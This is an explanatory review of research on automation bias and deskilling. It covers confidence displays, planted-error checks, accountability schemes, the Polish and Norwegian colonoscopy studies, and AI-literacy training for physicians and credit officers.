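A confidence display shows people which advice to doubt, so it could directly improve their discrimination between right and wrong advice. For this to work, the system has to be calibrated, meaning that its displayed confidence matches how often it is correct. If a model assigns 80% confidence to its recommendation on each of 100 loan applications, about 80 of those recommendations should turn out right. If only 60 do, the model is overconfident.

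But calibration isn't enough. A model that is right on 900 of 1,000 applications could show 90% confidence on every one and be perfectly calibrated, but the credit officer wouldn't know which ones to check. Suppose instead that it shows 98% on 800 applications and 58% on the other 200, and that both figures are accurate. It still makes 100 errors, but 84 of them are now among the 200 low-confidence applications. She can read those carefully and accept most of the others. The remaining 16 errors will be harder to catch than before, because the model now shows 98% confidence on those applications.

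Language models' confidence ratings are often a poor guide to whether their answers are right. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a test in which 16 models interpreted 200 radiology cases and rated their confidence from 0 to 4. Although they could answer "I don't know", many gave wrong findings with full confidence. Showing such ratings to a doctor would make these errors harder to catch. Even a sensible display may have little effect, since Buçinca and colleagues found no significant benefit from adding a confidence figure when their simulated AI was unsure.

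Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a display that draws on more than the model's assessment of its own answers. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked on six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. All the physicians had been trained to use AI, but such training had not been enough to prevent automation bias in the researchers' earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

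Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw two cues: ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to remind them that it makes mistakes, and a confidence rating for each recommendation, shown with a coloured light. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each gave a confidence rating for the recommendation, and the software averaged the ratings. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. Averaging should reduce the effect of one badly calibrated model.

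Reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from, and physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging, because the cues take seconds to read and the software can produce them automatically. But the interval is wide, and the trial tested both cues together, so either one might account for most of the difference.

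The headline result also combines the sound and the flawed recommendations. Physicians might have improved on both, or they might equally have gained 20 points on the flawed cases and lost 5 on the sound ones, which also averages about 7.6. At a hospital where one recommendation in ten is flawed, that second pattern would lower scores by about 2.5 points. It is plausible because three models will rarely all be 100% confident, so physicians probably saw few green lights and many warnings.

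Planted errors may also be easier for other models to notice than the mistakes a model makes naturally. If GPT-5.1 misreads a case because the symptoms are misleading, the other two models may misread it too, and GPT-5.1 supplies a third of the rating. A hospital should therefore test the lights on real past errors before it lets doctors rely on them.

### Planted errors and immediate feedback

People stop checking partly because they rarely find errors, and an organisation can change that by planting some. Airport security services do this with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. The screener learns at once whether she spotted the inserted weapon.

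Take the clerk whose system gets 5 payments in 1,000 wrong. If she checks every payment and catches 80% of errors, she finds one error in 250 checks. If her manager mixes 20 false payments into the 1,000, which the software cancels if she approves them, she finds about one in 50. Her work is less monotonous, and the manager learns what share of errors she catches. The firm otherwise can't know this, because nobody has a list of the real errors she missed. Measuring it precisely takes a while. If she catches 15 of the first 20 false payments, her true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 90%.

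Flight simulator studies offer some support for planting errors, since people monitored a machine better when its reliability varied. But planted errors can also make the clerk check too much. She now sees errors at five times the real rate, and for small payments a full check costs the firm more than it saves. Planting errors makes more sense where a missed error would do serious harm, as with bombs or drug doses. It can also make people suspicious of good advice, so the manager should count the correct payments the clerk wrongly stops as well as the false ones she catches. If the planted errors are all of one kind, she may get better at finding those without getting better at finding real ones.

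Planting errors also lets people get immediate feedback in jobs where the truth normally takes years to emerge. Feedback seems to help. In Shaw and Nave's chatbot experiments, people who received it together with payment rejected more wrong answers and accepted slightly more right ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues included practice with feedback in all their maze studies because people in early trials behaved erratically until they got used to the AI.

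A bank can also mix in old applications whose outcomes it knows, along with the recommendations the model would have made. The officer then learns within minutes when she was wrong to follow the model and when she was wrong to override it. Feedback on planted errors alone teaches her only when she was wrong to follow it. But old files can't provide feedback on firms that the bank refused.

### Accountability for the process or the outcome

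An organisation can hold people accountable for how a decision turned out or for how they reached it. Rewards for good outcomes work in some experiments. In one of the maze studies, with 114 participants, people followed wrong advice less often when a correct answer earned them more money. In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who ran the earlier flight-simulator experiment, reported that students made fewer automation errors when they were held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance.

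Outcomes show more clearly whether a decision was good in a maze than in bank lending. If a loan officer sensibly lends to ten firms that each have a 10% risk of default, at least one will probably fail. Blaming her for that loan teaches her little about lending, and it may teach her to defer to the model. If she followed the model, she can point to its score, but if she overrode it, the failure looks like her own mistake. It is then safest for her to follow the model whenever they disagree, even when she has good reason to think it is wrong.

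Accountability for the process avoids this, because an auditor asks what the officer checked and whether her reasons were good at the time. If officers have to give reasons only when they override the model, the extra work will discourage overrides, as it did in the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues. The auditor should therefore choose files at random, including those where the officer agreed with the model.

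This adds paperwork, and officers can learn to write "reviewed accounts, no concerns" without having opened them. An auditor can make this harder by asking for something only an officer who had checked would know, such as the strongest evidence in the accounts against the model's recommendation. Having to find that evidence before deciding is also a form of cognitive forcing, so the bank should check whether it makes officers' overrides more accurate or only more frequent.

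## Does relying on AI erode the skills needed to check it?

Relying on AI can keep beginners from acquiring the skills they need to check it, at least when the AI does the work for them. It is less clear that experienced people lose skills they already have. Two studies tested this directly on doctors who look for growths in the bowel, and only one found a loss.

### Losing a skill, never learning it and not using it

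A credit officer who has worked with a scoring model for five years may judge files badly without it for several reasons. She may have lost the skill she once had, which is deskilling. She may have joined the bank after the model arrived and never learned, which Berzin and Topol call never-skilling, according to *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*. Or she may still have the ability but make less effort when no score appears. A few weeks without the model might restore her effort, whereas an officer who never learned would need years of training.

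Berzin and Topol add mis-skilling, in which people learn the AI's mistakes. If a model underrates seasonal businesses, a loan officer who learned the job from its output might come to believe that they are bad risks.

To show deskilling, researchers have to test people without the AI tool, before they start using it and again later, and compare them with similar people who never used it. To show that the loss is more than a habit, they have to retest the tool's users after a period of working without it. Beginners have no skill to lose, so researchers have to compare people who learned with the tool to those who learned without it, and test both groups unaided.

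Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose tracking unaided performance as a rate:

drift = (later unaided performance − earlier unaided performance) / time between the tests

They treat a drift of zero or more as a sign that people are keeping their abilities. This makes sense for experienced staff but can be misleading for trainees. Suppose a trainee would improve from 50% to 75% correct in a year of ordinary work, but only to 60% in a year of working with AI. Her drift would be positive even though she missed more than half of the improvement she would otherwise have made.

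Opinion surveys can't establish whether relying on AI erodes skills. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* reports widespread concern about lost skills among lung specialists in ten countries, most of whom worked where AI was still rare. The survey did not measure their performance.

### The Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies

Colonoscopy suits this research because it has a simple measure of skill. A doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Her adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one, and a higher rate is associated with better cancer prevention. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the video as she works.

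Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 very experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. Because of a trial, the AI was on some days and off on others, so the doctors still did about half their examinations without it. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% in the three months before the AI arrived to 22.4% in the three months after, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

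Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it and after it was removed. The AI raised the inexperienced doctors' detection rate from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had it. After it was removed, neither the inexperienced nor the experienced doctors performed significantly better or worse than before they had it.

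| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| Unaided examinations | 1,443 | 2,120 (experienced), 1,154 (inexperienced) |
| Timing of the later measurement | While doctors still used AI on other days | After doctors had stopped using AI |
| What counts as a find | An adenoma of any size | A polyp of 5 mm or more, sized by eye |
| Examinations with a find, before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3% and 27.2%; inexperienced: 31.9% and 36.3% |
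| Odds ratio (interval) | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | Experienced: 0.93 (0.76–1.12); inexperienced: 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

The odds of a find are the share of examinations with a find divided by the share without one. An odds ratio of 1 means the odds did not change, and a ratio below 1 means they fell.

The Polish decline has other possible causes. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take patients off their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know how long the doctors spent looking or why more than a third of the patients had come.

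The results with AI strengthen this doubt. The same doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when using AI, less than the 28.4% they had found without it in the earlier period. Randomised trials suggest that AI raises detection by about 8 percentage points on average. If the patients were similar in both periods, the doctors must have become so much worse that they couldn't match their old rate even with AI. A change in the patients seems a simpler explanation, though the gap between 25.3% and 28.4% could also be chance.

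Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials exaggerate the benefit of AI because doctors in the comparison group have become worse at working without it.

Detection rates fell by 8 and 12 points at the two centres where they had been highest at the start, and by about 1 and 4 points at the other two. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average by chance. They had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so they can't show whether detection also fell elsewhere that winter.

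The Norwegian study has no such group either, and its finding of "no significant change" is less reassuring than it sounds. For the experienced doctors, the interval of 0.76 to 1.12 means that a rate of 28.3% could have ended up between about 23% and 31%. A lasting loss as large as the main Polish estimate is therefore unlikely, but a loss of 5 points is still possible. For the inexperienced doctors, the range is about 27% to 39%, so either a harmful loss or a substantial gain is possible.

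The intervals are wide partly because the groups were small. Pedersen and colleagues planned for 688 examinations per phase in each group, but an 80% chance of detecting a change from 30% to 35% requires about 1,375 per phase by the standard formula.

These odds ratios account for differences between doctors but not between patients. In the last phase, the inexperienced doctors had older patients and fewer patients with inflammatory bowel disease. Both changes make detection more likely, so they could hide a small loss of skill. The apparent rise from 31.9% to 36.3% is also misleading, because three of the seven inexperienced doctors, all with below-average detection rates from the start, did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase.

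The inexperienced doctors had also gained about 17 months of practice by then. If they would normally have improved in that time, their unchanged detection rate could mean that AI kept them from improving. But Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates stopped rising after their first 300 colonoscopies, so these doctors may not have improved much even without AI.

### Can both results be right?

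Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. Doctors who have AI on some days may get used to waiting for its prompts, then recover once they no longer have it at all. An earlier experiment found that doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they used AI. If Pedersen and colleagues are right, the Polish doctors still had their skill but used it less.

The studies also measured success differently. AI helps mainly with small growths, and the Norwegian study excluded anything under 5 mm. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas, which are closer to becoming cancer, was almost the same before and after (0.062 and 0.063 per examination), although they were too rare for a precise comparison. Both results would make sense if doctors had become worse only at finding small adenomas.

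The experienced Norwegians may also have had little chance to become dependent on AI. They found no more polyps with it than without it, perhaps because they paid it little attention.

A Japanese study is evidence against the idea that switching between working with and without AI erodes skill. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at a hospital that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Over three years and 4,712 matched patients, adenoma detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who started with high detection rates improved. But three years of experience could have offset a loss of skill. The researchers also accept in their *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that unmeasured differences between patients probably affected some results, since doctors found more invasive cancers without AI than with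 it.

The colonoscopy evidence gives hospitals a reason to measure how well doctors perform without AI, but it doesn't establish that AI makes experienced doctors worse. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe the Polish study as hypothesis-generating in their reply to letters about it, and they call for rigorous trials.

### Pilots and accountants after years of automation

Three months may be too short for a skill to fade, but airline pilots have worked with automation for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the plane by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without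 a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument.

Someone who reviews AI output needs cognitive skills more than manual ones. A credit officer's job takes little manual skill, but she has to keep track of the firm's situation and notice when the score doesn't fit it. The pilots who had more trouble with cognitive tasks like these also tended to report that their minds wandered more while the automation was flying. This suggests that it may matter whether people keep following the work even when they aren't doing it.

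In Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots flew less precisely than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did. The Polish researchers cite this as evidence that excessive automation has weakened pilots' manual skills. But long-haul pilots make far fewer landings, so the experiment is better evidence that skills fade without practice than that automation itself is harmful. It also compared different pilots at one point in time, so it can't show how much skill any of them had lost.

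*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), by Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, describes an accounting firm that had used software for years to manage fixed assets such as buildings and machinery. When the firm stopped using it, the accountants found they no longer knew how to do the work properly themselves. Neither they nor their managers had noticed the loss while the software worked. The staff had come to trust the software and paid less attention to what it did, so they had fewer chances to notice how little they still understood.

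The researchers relied on interviews, so they can't say how much skill the accountants had lost, or how many had ever had it. The case is more useful as a warning that a firm may not notice missing skills until the software is gone, since this firm's ordinary performance measures covered accountants and software together.

### What people learn when AI does the exercises

The evidence on beginners is stronger because researchers have randomly assigned them to learn with or without AI. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. After a teacher reviewed a maths topic, the students practised with their notes alone or with one of two tools based on GPT-4. Then they all took an exam without help.

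One tool worked like an ordinary chatbot. Students who had it did 48% better on the practice problems than the comparison group, who practised with notes, but 17% worse on the exam. The other tool had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and was set up to give hints rather than answers. It raised practice scores by 127%, and its users did about as well on the exam as the comparison group.

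The second tool avoided the harm, but a huge gain in practice produced no clear gain in learning. The result therefore doesn't prove that a well-designed tutor solves the problem, though it is often cited as proof. A teacher who looked only at practice scores would have thought that both tools worked very well. Students who used the ordinary chatbot also didn't realize they had learned less.

The ordinary chatbot also gave wrong answers about half the time. A more accurate model might do less harm because it would mislead students less often, or it might equally do more because they would have even less reason to work anything out. The exam came right after practice, so the experiment doesn't show how much the students would have known months later.

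Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar effect among adults in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a randomised study from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete two tasks with a Python library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the code for them. In a quiz afterwards, the group given AI averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The AI group completed the tasks only about two minutes faster, a difference that could be due to chance.

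The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code doesn't work. Programmers also have to do this when they review code written by AI. People who worked without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own, which may be how they learned.

Among the programmers with AI, those who asked it to explain concepts or questioned it about the code it had produced scored much better than those who handed over the whole task. But the programmers chose how to use it, so the gap may partly reflect how curious or capable they already were. The study also covers only about an hour of work, so it doesn't show whether the lower scorers would have caught up in their first weeks on a real project.

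Some medical trainees have done better after learning with AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three Polish doctors who had trained in colonoscopy with AI and three who had trained without it. In their first 1,000 unaided examinations each, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The researchers think the first group learned to inspect the bowel more thoroughly because they received frequent alerts during training.

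The study included 6,000 patients, but it compared only three doctors with three others and did not assign them at random. The paper cites detection rates between 14% and 36% among trainees. With differences that large, one talented doctor could account for the 5-point gap.

In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees practised stitching kidney wounds with a surgical robot while an AI showed them the path an expert would take. They still had to make every stitch, and they stayed ahead of the comparison group in three sessions without guidance. By contrast, the programmers who handed over their tasks let the AI do the part they were supposed to learn, and many students with the ordinary chatbot presumably did the same. This difference would explain much of the disagreement between the studies, though no experiment has compared the two kinds of help across all these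 fields.

### Where the next reviewers come from

A senior credit officer can spot a bad recommendation because she has analysed thousands of files herself. If an AI model now does that analysis, her successor will have to review it without that experience. Bainbridge similarly observed in 1983 that former manual operators were supervising the automated plants of the time, and that later generations couldn't be expected to have their skills.

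Trainees need practice as well as exposure to finished work. *Ontological deskilling* describes how they lose opportunities for repetition, correction and consolidation when automated systems take over tasks. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* argues that young doctors may never form reliable mental models of disease if AI spares them the struggle of reaching a diagnosis. Neither paper measures this effect, but their arguments are consistent with the results for students and programmers.

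The problem affects junior staff most, since they still have to build the skill and their routine work is often the easiest to hand over to AI. It can also affect senior staff. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that an experienced doctor may know little about a particular presentation of a disease, and in that case she resembles a trainee.

An organisation may not notice for years that its staff are losing the skills needed to check AI. Suppose a bank has 40 credit officers who all learned the job before it introduced an AI model. Each year, three of them leave and are replaced by recruits who learned with the model. After eight years, 24 of the 40 officers have never analysed files without it. The remaining 16 may still catch most of the serious errors, so the bank's results look fine. If the model has improved, the recruits also need more skill than their predecessors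 did to improve on its work.

The bank also has little incentive to prevent this. Letting a junior officer spend a day on an analysis that the model does in a minute costs money now, and a competitor may hire her once she is good at it. Recruiting officers trained by another bank is cheaper, but this stops working if every bank does it.

AI may let juniors learn faster, but only if they find out afterwards which of its recommendations were wrong. An officer who reviews 3,000 prepared files a year sees far more firms than one who prepares 300 by hand, and she can ask the AI questions at any time.

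### Which skills may lapse

Not every loss of skill is a problem. In a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise one part of a task less and focus more on others. With AI detecting polyps, a doctor might concentrate on bringing every fold of the bowel into view. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is unavailable, working poorly or misleading.

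People compare relying on AI to relying on calculators or autopilot, but the two comparisons have different implications. Few people need long division to check a calculator, because it is almost never wrong. Pilots still have to practise manual flying, because they must take over if the autopilot disconnects.

With one addition, the letter's condition can serve as a test. An organisation can let a skill lapse if people can do without it when the AI is unavailable or wrong, and if nobody needs it to learn another skill the organisation has to keep.

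A credit officer still needs to know how to read a cash-flow statement, because that is how she would notice that a score is wrong. She can safely forget how to calculate a repayment schedule by hand, since one program can check another's calculation. Copying figures from a firm's accounts into the bank's forms is a harder case. The work is dull, and software can do and check it, but it may be how juniors become familiar with accounts. If the bank automates the copying, it has to find another way to teach them.

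Whether a skill can safely lapse also depends on how soon it would be needed. A bank can let a skill lapse if staff can relearn it in a week and the work can wait that long, but a doctor has no time to relearn one during an examination.

Spotting polyps currently fails the test. In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov warn that doctors who look for the AI's markings instead of for polyps may miss lesions that the AI doesn't detect. Current systems also don't warn a doctor when she withdraws the camera too fast or leaves part of the bowel out of view.

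### Practising without the tool

Both letters recommend regular periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off. Recent practice predicted how well the pilots flew by hand, which supports this. But the Polish doctors did 47% of their examinations without AI in the second period, and their unaided detection rate still fell. If AI caused that decline, switching it off on some days is not enough to prevent one, though the cause may have been something else, in which case the study gives hospitals less reason to worry.

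Doing ordinary work without AI may not be enough to maintain these skills, because a doctor who misses an adenoma usually doesn't find out. Practicing on recorded examinations with known findings would give her immediate feedback, and old loan applications with known outcomes can do the same for a credit officer. Doctors could also practice this way without withholding a useful tool from patients.

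Stored cases also make it easier to measure how well doctors work without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to track performance with and without AI as separate indicators, and the same tracking would have alerted the accounting firm much earlier. But results from real patients are too imprecise to assess a single doctor. If she finds adenomas in about 30% of patients and does 100 unaided examinations before she starts using AI and 100 after, chance alone can easily produce a difference of up to 13 percentage points, twice the decline in the Polish study. If every doctor reviews the same recorded examinations, differences between patients don't affect the comparison, and the hospital can include as many difficult cases as it likes.

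A bank could do something similar by hiding the score on one file in 20 until the loan officer has written down her own decision. She still sees the score before the loan goes out, so the bank loses little accuracy. It should hide the score much more often for junior officers, who are still learning the skill that senior officers only have to maintain. Nobody has yet shown how much unaided practice either group needs.

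## Which skills do joint decisions need, and can training supply them?

Practising without the tool maintains people's ability to do the task themselves, but joint decisions also require them to know where the system fails, check what it claims and decide when to overrule it. Training can teach people facts about AI, but there is little evidence that it improves their decisions. In one trial, physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did markedly worse when half of ChatGPT's recommendations contained errors.

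### Seven skills and how to test them

Raees and Papangelis cite a definition of appropriate reliance that combines the ability to tell right advice from wrong with the ability to act accordingly. A credit officer who suspects that a score is wrong but doesn't dare to override it has the first ability but not the second. Both draw on more specific skills, which a bank could test separately.

| Skill | A test for a credit officer |
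|---|---|
| Forming an independent view | Decide on old applications before seeing the model's recommendation, then compare the decisions with what happened |
| Framing the question | Write a request to a language model about a firm, which a colleague checks for missing facts and for hints at the answer she wants |
| Knowing where the system fails | Predict which of 100 applications the model gets wrong |
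| Verifying a claim | Find the one false statement in an AI summary, with the firm's accounts at hand and ten minutes to do it |
| Judging her own competence against the system's | Estimate how often she and the model are each right about seasonal firms, then look at the records |
| Deciding when to override | Make final decisions on a mix of right and wrong recommendations, and count the errors her overrides correct and the errors they introduce |
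| Recording why | Write a note from which a colleague can tell what evidence settled the case |

Separate tests are useful because the same mistake can have different causes. An officer who approves a loan based on a false summary may not know that language models invent figures. Or she may know this but be unable to find the right page in the accounts, or find the page, see the discrepancy and defer to the model anyway. A lecture on invented figures would help only in the first case.

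*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) proposes measuring how well people can predict a language model's errors, instead of how accurate the person and the model are together. Suppose a model is wrong on 10 of 100 applications, and the officer reviewing them picks the 20 answers she trusts least. A random 20 would include two errors on average. If hers include seven, she can concentrate on a fifth of the applications and still cover most of the errors, though she then has to recognise them.

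Someone who is good at a job may still misjudge whether she or the AI is better at a particular task. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), 95 people with and without tutoring experience judged whether tutors had praised students correctly, with help from GPT-4 models. They did better with the AI than without it, but worse than the AI alone. The experienced tutors had good reason to trust their own judgement in general, but on this task they often overrode correct suggestions. Those without experience followed the AI more consistently and gained more from it.

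Deciding when to override an AI is hard for most people. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with an AI that was right 75% of the time, people's overrides were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. People relied on the advice appropriately in 61.8% to 66.9% of cases, depending on how the researchers presented it, while always following the AI would have reached 75%.

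The better presentations made people follow the AI more often, but didn't help them tell its right advice from its wrong advice. Training could also make people follow the AI more often, or less often if it mainly teaches suspicion, without making them better at telling the two apart.

### Physicians with 20 hours of training

The trial by Qazi and colleagues is the clearest evidence that people with AI training remain vulnerable to wrong advice. It ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025 with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Participants needed at least ten hours of instruction, including hands-on practice, according to *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, MedPath's copy of the trial's registration.

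The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult their normal reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For 22 physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations on three of the cases. The other 22 saw the recommendations without these errors. The errors were subtle but clinically significant, and the researchers thought a trained doctor should be able to spot them. The cases came in random order so that nobody could detect a pattern.

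Blinded reviewers scored both the reasoning and the diagnosis in each answer. The group with planted errors scored 73.3% and the other group 84.9%. The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the diagnosis that physicians considered most likely, the adjusted difference was 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

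These averages include the three cases in which both groups saw sound advice. If the planted errors made no difference in those cases, they lowered scores by about 28 points on each of the other three. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger among those who did.

The overall score also depends heavily on one answer, the top diagnosis. AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025) gives 2 points for the best top diagnosis in the April plan. The version MedPath copied during recruitment gives 18. If each of a physician's three possible diagnoses earns one point for supporting evidence and one for opposing evidence, the later scheme has a maximum of 30 points, and the top diagnosis makes up 60% of it. Most of the 14-point difference would then come from physicians settling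 on the wrong diagnosis, and much less from their written reasoning. This weighting is defensible because the final diagnosis matters a great deal to a patient, but "diagnostic reasoning" is a slightly misleading name for the result.

The trial can't show whether the training helped, because every physician received it and there is no untrained group to compare them with. The course halved the harm if untrained physicians would have lost 28 points overall, but had no effect if they would also have lost 14.

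The trial also had no group that worked without ChatGPT. Physicians in the comparison group could read sound recommendations from ChatGPT, although the abstract of a talk by Qazi (2026), in *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, describes the 14 points as a drop relative to "unassisted physicians". Part of the difference therefore comes from help that the physicians with flawed advice didn't get, and those physicians may have done better or worse than they would have alone.

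The 27.5-point gain that the same abstract attributes to AI-literacy training came from giving trained physicians a language model. In the earlier trial, reported in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, all 60 physicians had the training, and the researchers then randomised who could use a language model. Among the 58 who finished, those with the model scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (22.8 to 32.2).

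The gain was only 2 points in the American trial by Goh and colleagues, but doctors there had a median score of 74% without GPT-4, so they had much less room to improve than doctors who scored 42.6%. The larger gain in Pakistan therefore doesn't show that training made the difference. Even with training, the Pakistani physicians didn't get the full benefit of the model, since the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than they did with it (5.5 to 17.5).

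### Does training change decisions?

To find out what a course does, researchers have to give it to some people and not to others, then show both groups the same mix of correct and incorrect advice. Qazi and colleagues could have done this with four groups of physicians, trained and untrained, each with and without planted errors in the advice. A useful course would reduce the harm from the errors without reducing the benefit from the correct advice.

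Evidence on whether training can supply these skills is scarce and mixed. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that AI-literacy teaching improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. But it also cites a 2025 preprint, co-written by Aru, in which a short AI-literacy intervention did not reduce overreliance on wrong recommendations from ChatGPT. Both findings can be right, because a student may think more carefully about when to ask a chatbot and still believe its wrong answers.

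Other researchers use what they call onboarding, showing people examples of a system's errors before they start work. The researchers group the cases the system gets wrong, describe what each group has in common and refine the description by comparing it with cases outside the group. For a credit model, the result might be a warning that it underrates seasonal businesses.

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* notes that only one earlier study, from 2023, carried out every stage of this process, and that its approach failed with language models. The process could fail because the model's errors have no pattern simple enough to describe, because the method picks out the wrong pattern, or because people learn the pattern but don't use it. Testing whether people can predict the model's errors helps to separate the last problem from the other two, which testing overall accuracy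 can't do. It may also be harder to teach people about language models than about credit scores, because a model may misread a clause in one contract and get an almost identical clause right in the next.

General information about accuracy is easier to provide, but it has to be meaningful to the people who receive it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* points out that an everyday user can do little with a model's score of 85% on MMLU, a standard test for language models. It suggests giving people simple summaries of how they should expect a system to behave, though this suggestion is not yet evidence that such teaching works.

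Feedback on people's own reliance looks promising, though Shaw and Nave tested it only together with payment. The content of the feedback should matter too. Suppose an officer handles 100 applications with a model that is right on 90. She follows 8 of its 10 wrong recommendations and overrides 12 of its 90 right ones, so she gets 80 decisions right. If the bank tells her only that she was right 80% of the time, she can't tell whether to trust the model more or less. If it also tells her that 2 of her 14 overrides were right, she can tell that her overrides are the bigger problem. A bank could easily randomise which officers get which kind of feedback if it has files with known outcomes.

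### Rating oneself and taking a test

Researchers often measure AI literacy by asking people to rate what they know and can do. These ratings are easy to collect, but a course can raise them without improving anyone's decisions.

In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people learned about language models through a role-play in which they trained as one. They later scored higher on an AI-literacy scale than a control group (55.22 against 51.44), though the scores appear to be self-ratings. The largest difference was in data literacy, where the trained group averaged 5.51 and the control group 4.41. The groups hardly differed on the two items about persuasion by AI, one on recognising it (5.53 against 5.42) and one on its influence (5.50 against 5.37), and both of these differences could easily be chance.

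Those two items are the closest to what a person needs when an AI gives her a confident wrong answer, so the higher total is weak evidence that she would resist it. The trained group also scored higher on programming AI (4.85 against 4.10). The role-play may have taught them something about programming AI, or they may just have felt more at home with the subject. Self-ratings can't distinguish between the two. A person's self-rating can even fall as her skill improves, if she learns how many ways a model can fail and becomes more modest about her ability to spot them.

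A test with right and wrong answers avoids this problem. Its questions might cover whether a language model can give a false reference for a true statement, or what a 90% confidence rating means. But an officer who knows that models invent figures could pass such a test and still approve the false summary on her screen, because she doesn't notice the invented figure at the end of a long day. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had 20 hours of instruction, including on evaluating output, and many apparently failed to apply it.

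A bank that wants to know whether its officers are ready will therefore learn more from the tests in the table above than from either kind of questionnaire. The tests take longer to prepare, and somebody has to know the correct answers. Self-ratings are still useful, because an officer who rates herself highly but does badly on the files needs a different conversation from one who knows she is struggling.

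### A curriculum for endoscopists

Professional bodies can't wait for all this evidence. In December 2025, the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy published *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, to train doctors who use AI to examine the digestive tract. A task force of 25 members drafted six statements. The members, technical advisers and a wider voting group then voted on them anonymously, and all six reached the required 80% agreement in the first round.

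| Phase | What the curriculum calls for | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Before adoption | Basic competence in standard endoscopy | 93% |
| Before adoption | A basic understanding of AI concepts, to evaluate tools critically | 90% |
| Before adoption | Programmes that teach AI literacy, with practical training on approved systems | 99% |
| Training | Awareness of biases in working with AI | 93% |
| Training | Training not to rely exclusively on AI for clinical decisions | 97% |
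| Independent use | Monitoring of quality indicators before, during and after introduction | 92% |

Teaching basic endoscopy before introducing AI reflects the view that a doctor needs to be able to handle the endoscope and interpret images before AI can help her. Mori and colleagues admit that no study directly supports this. They make no recommendation on whether trainees should have AI from the start or only after they have learned the basics.

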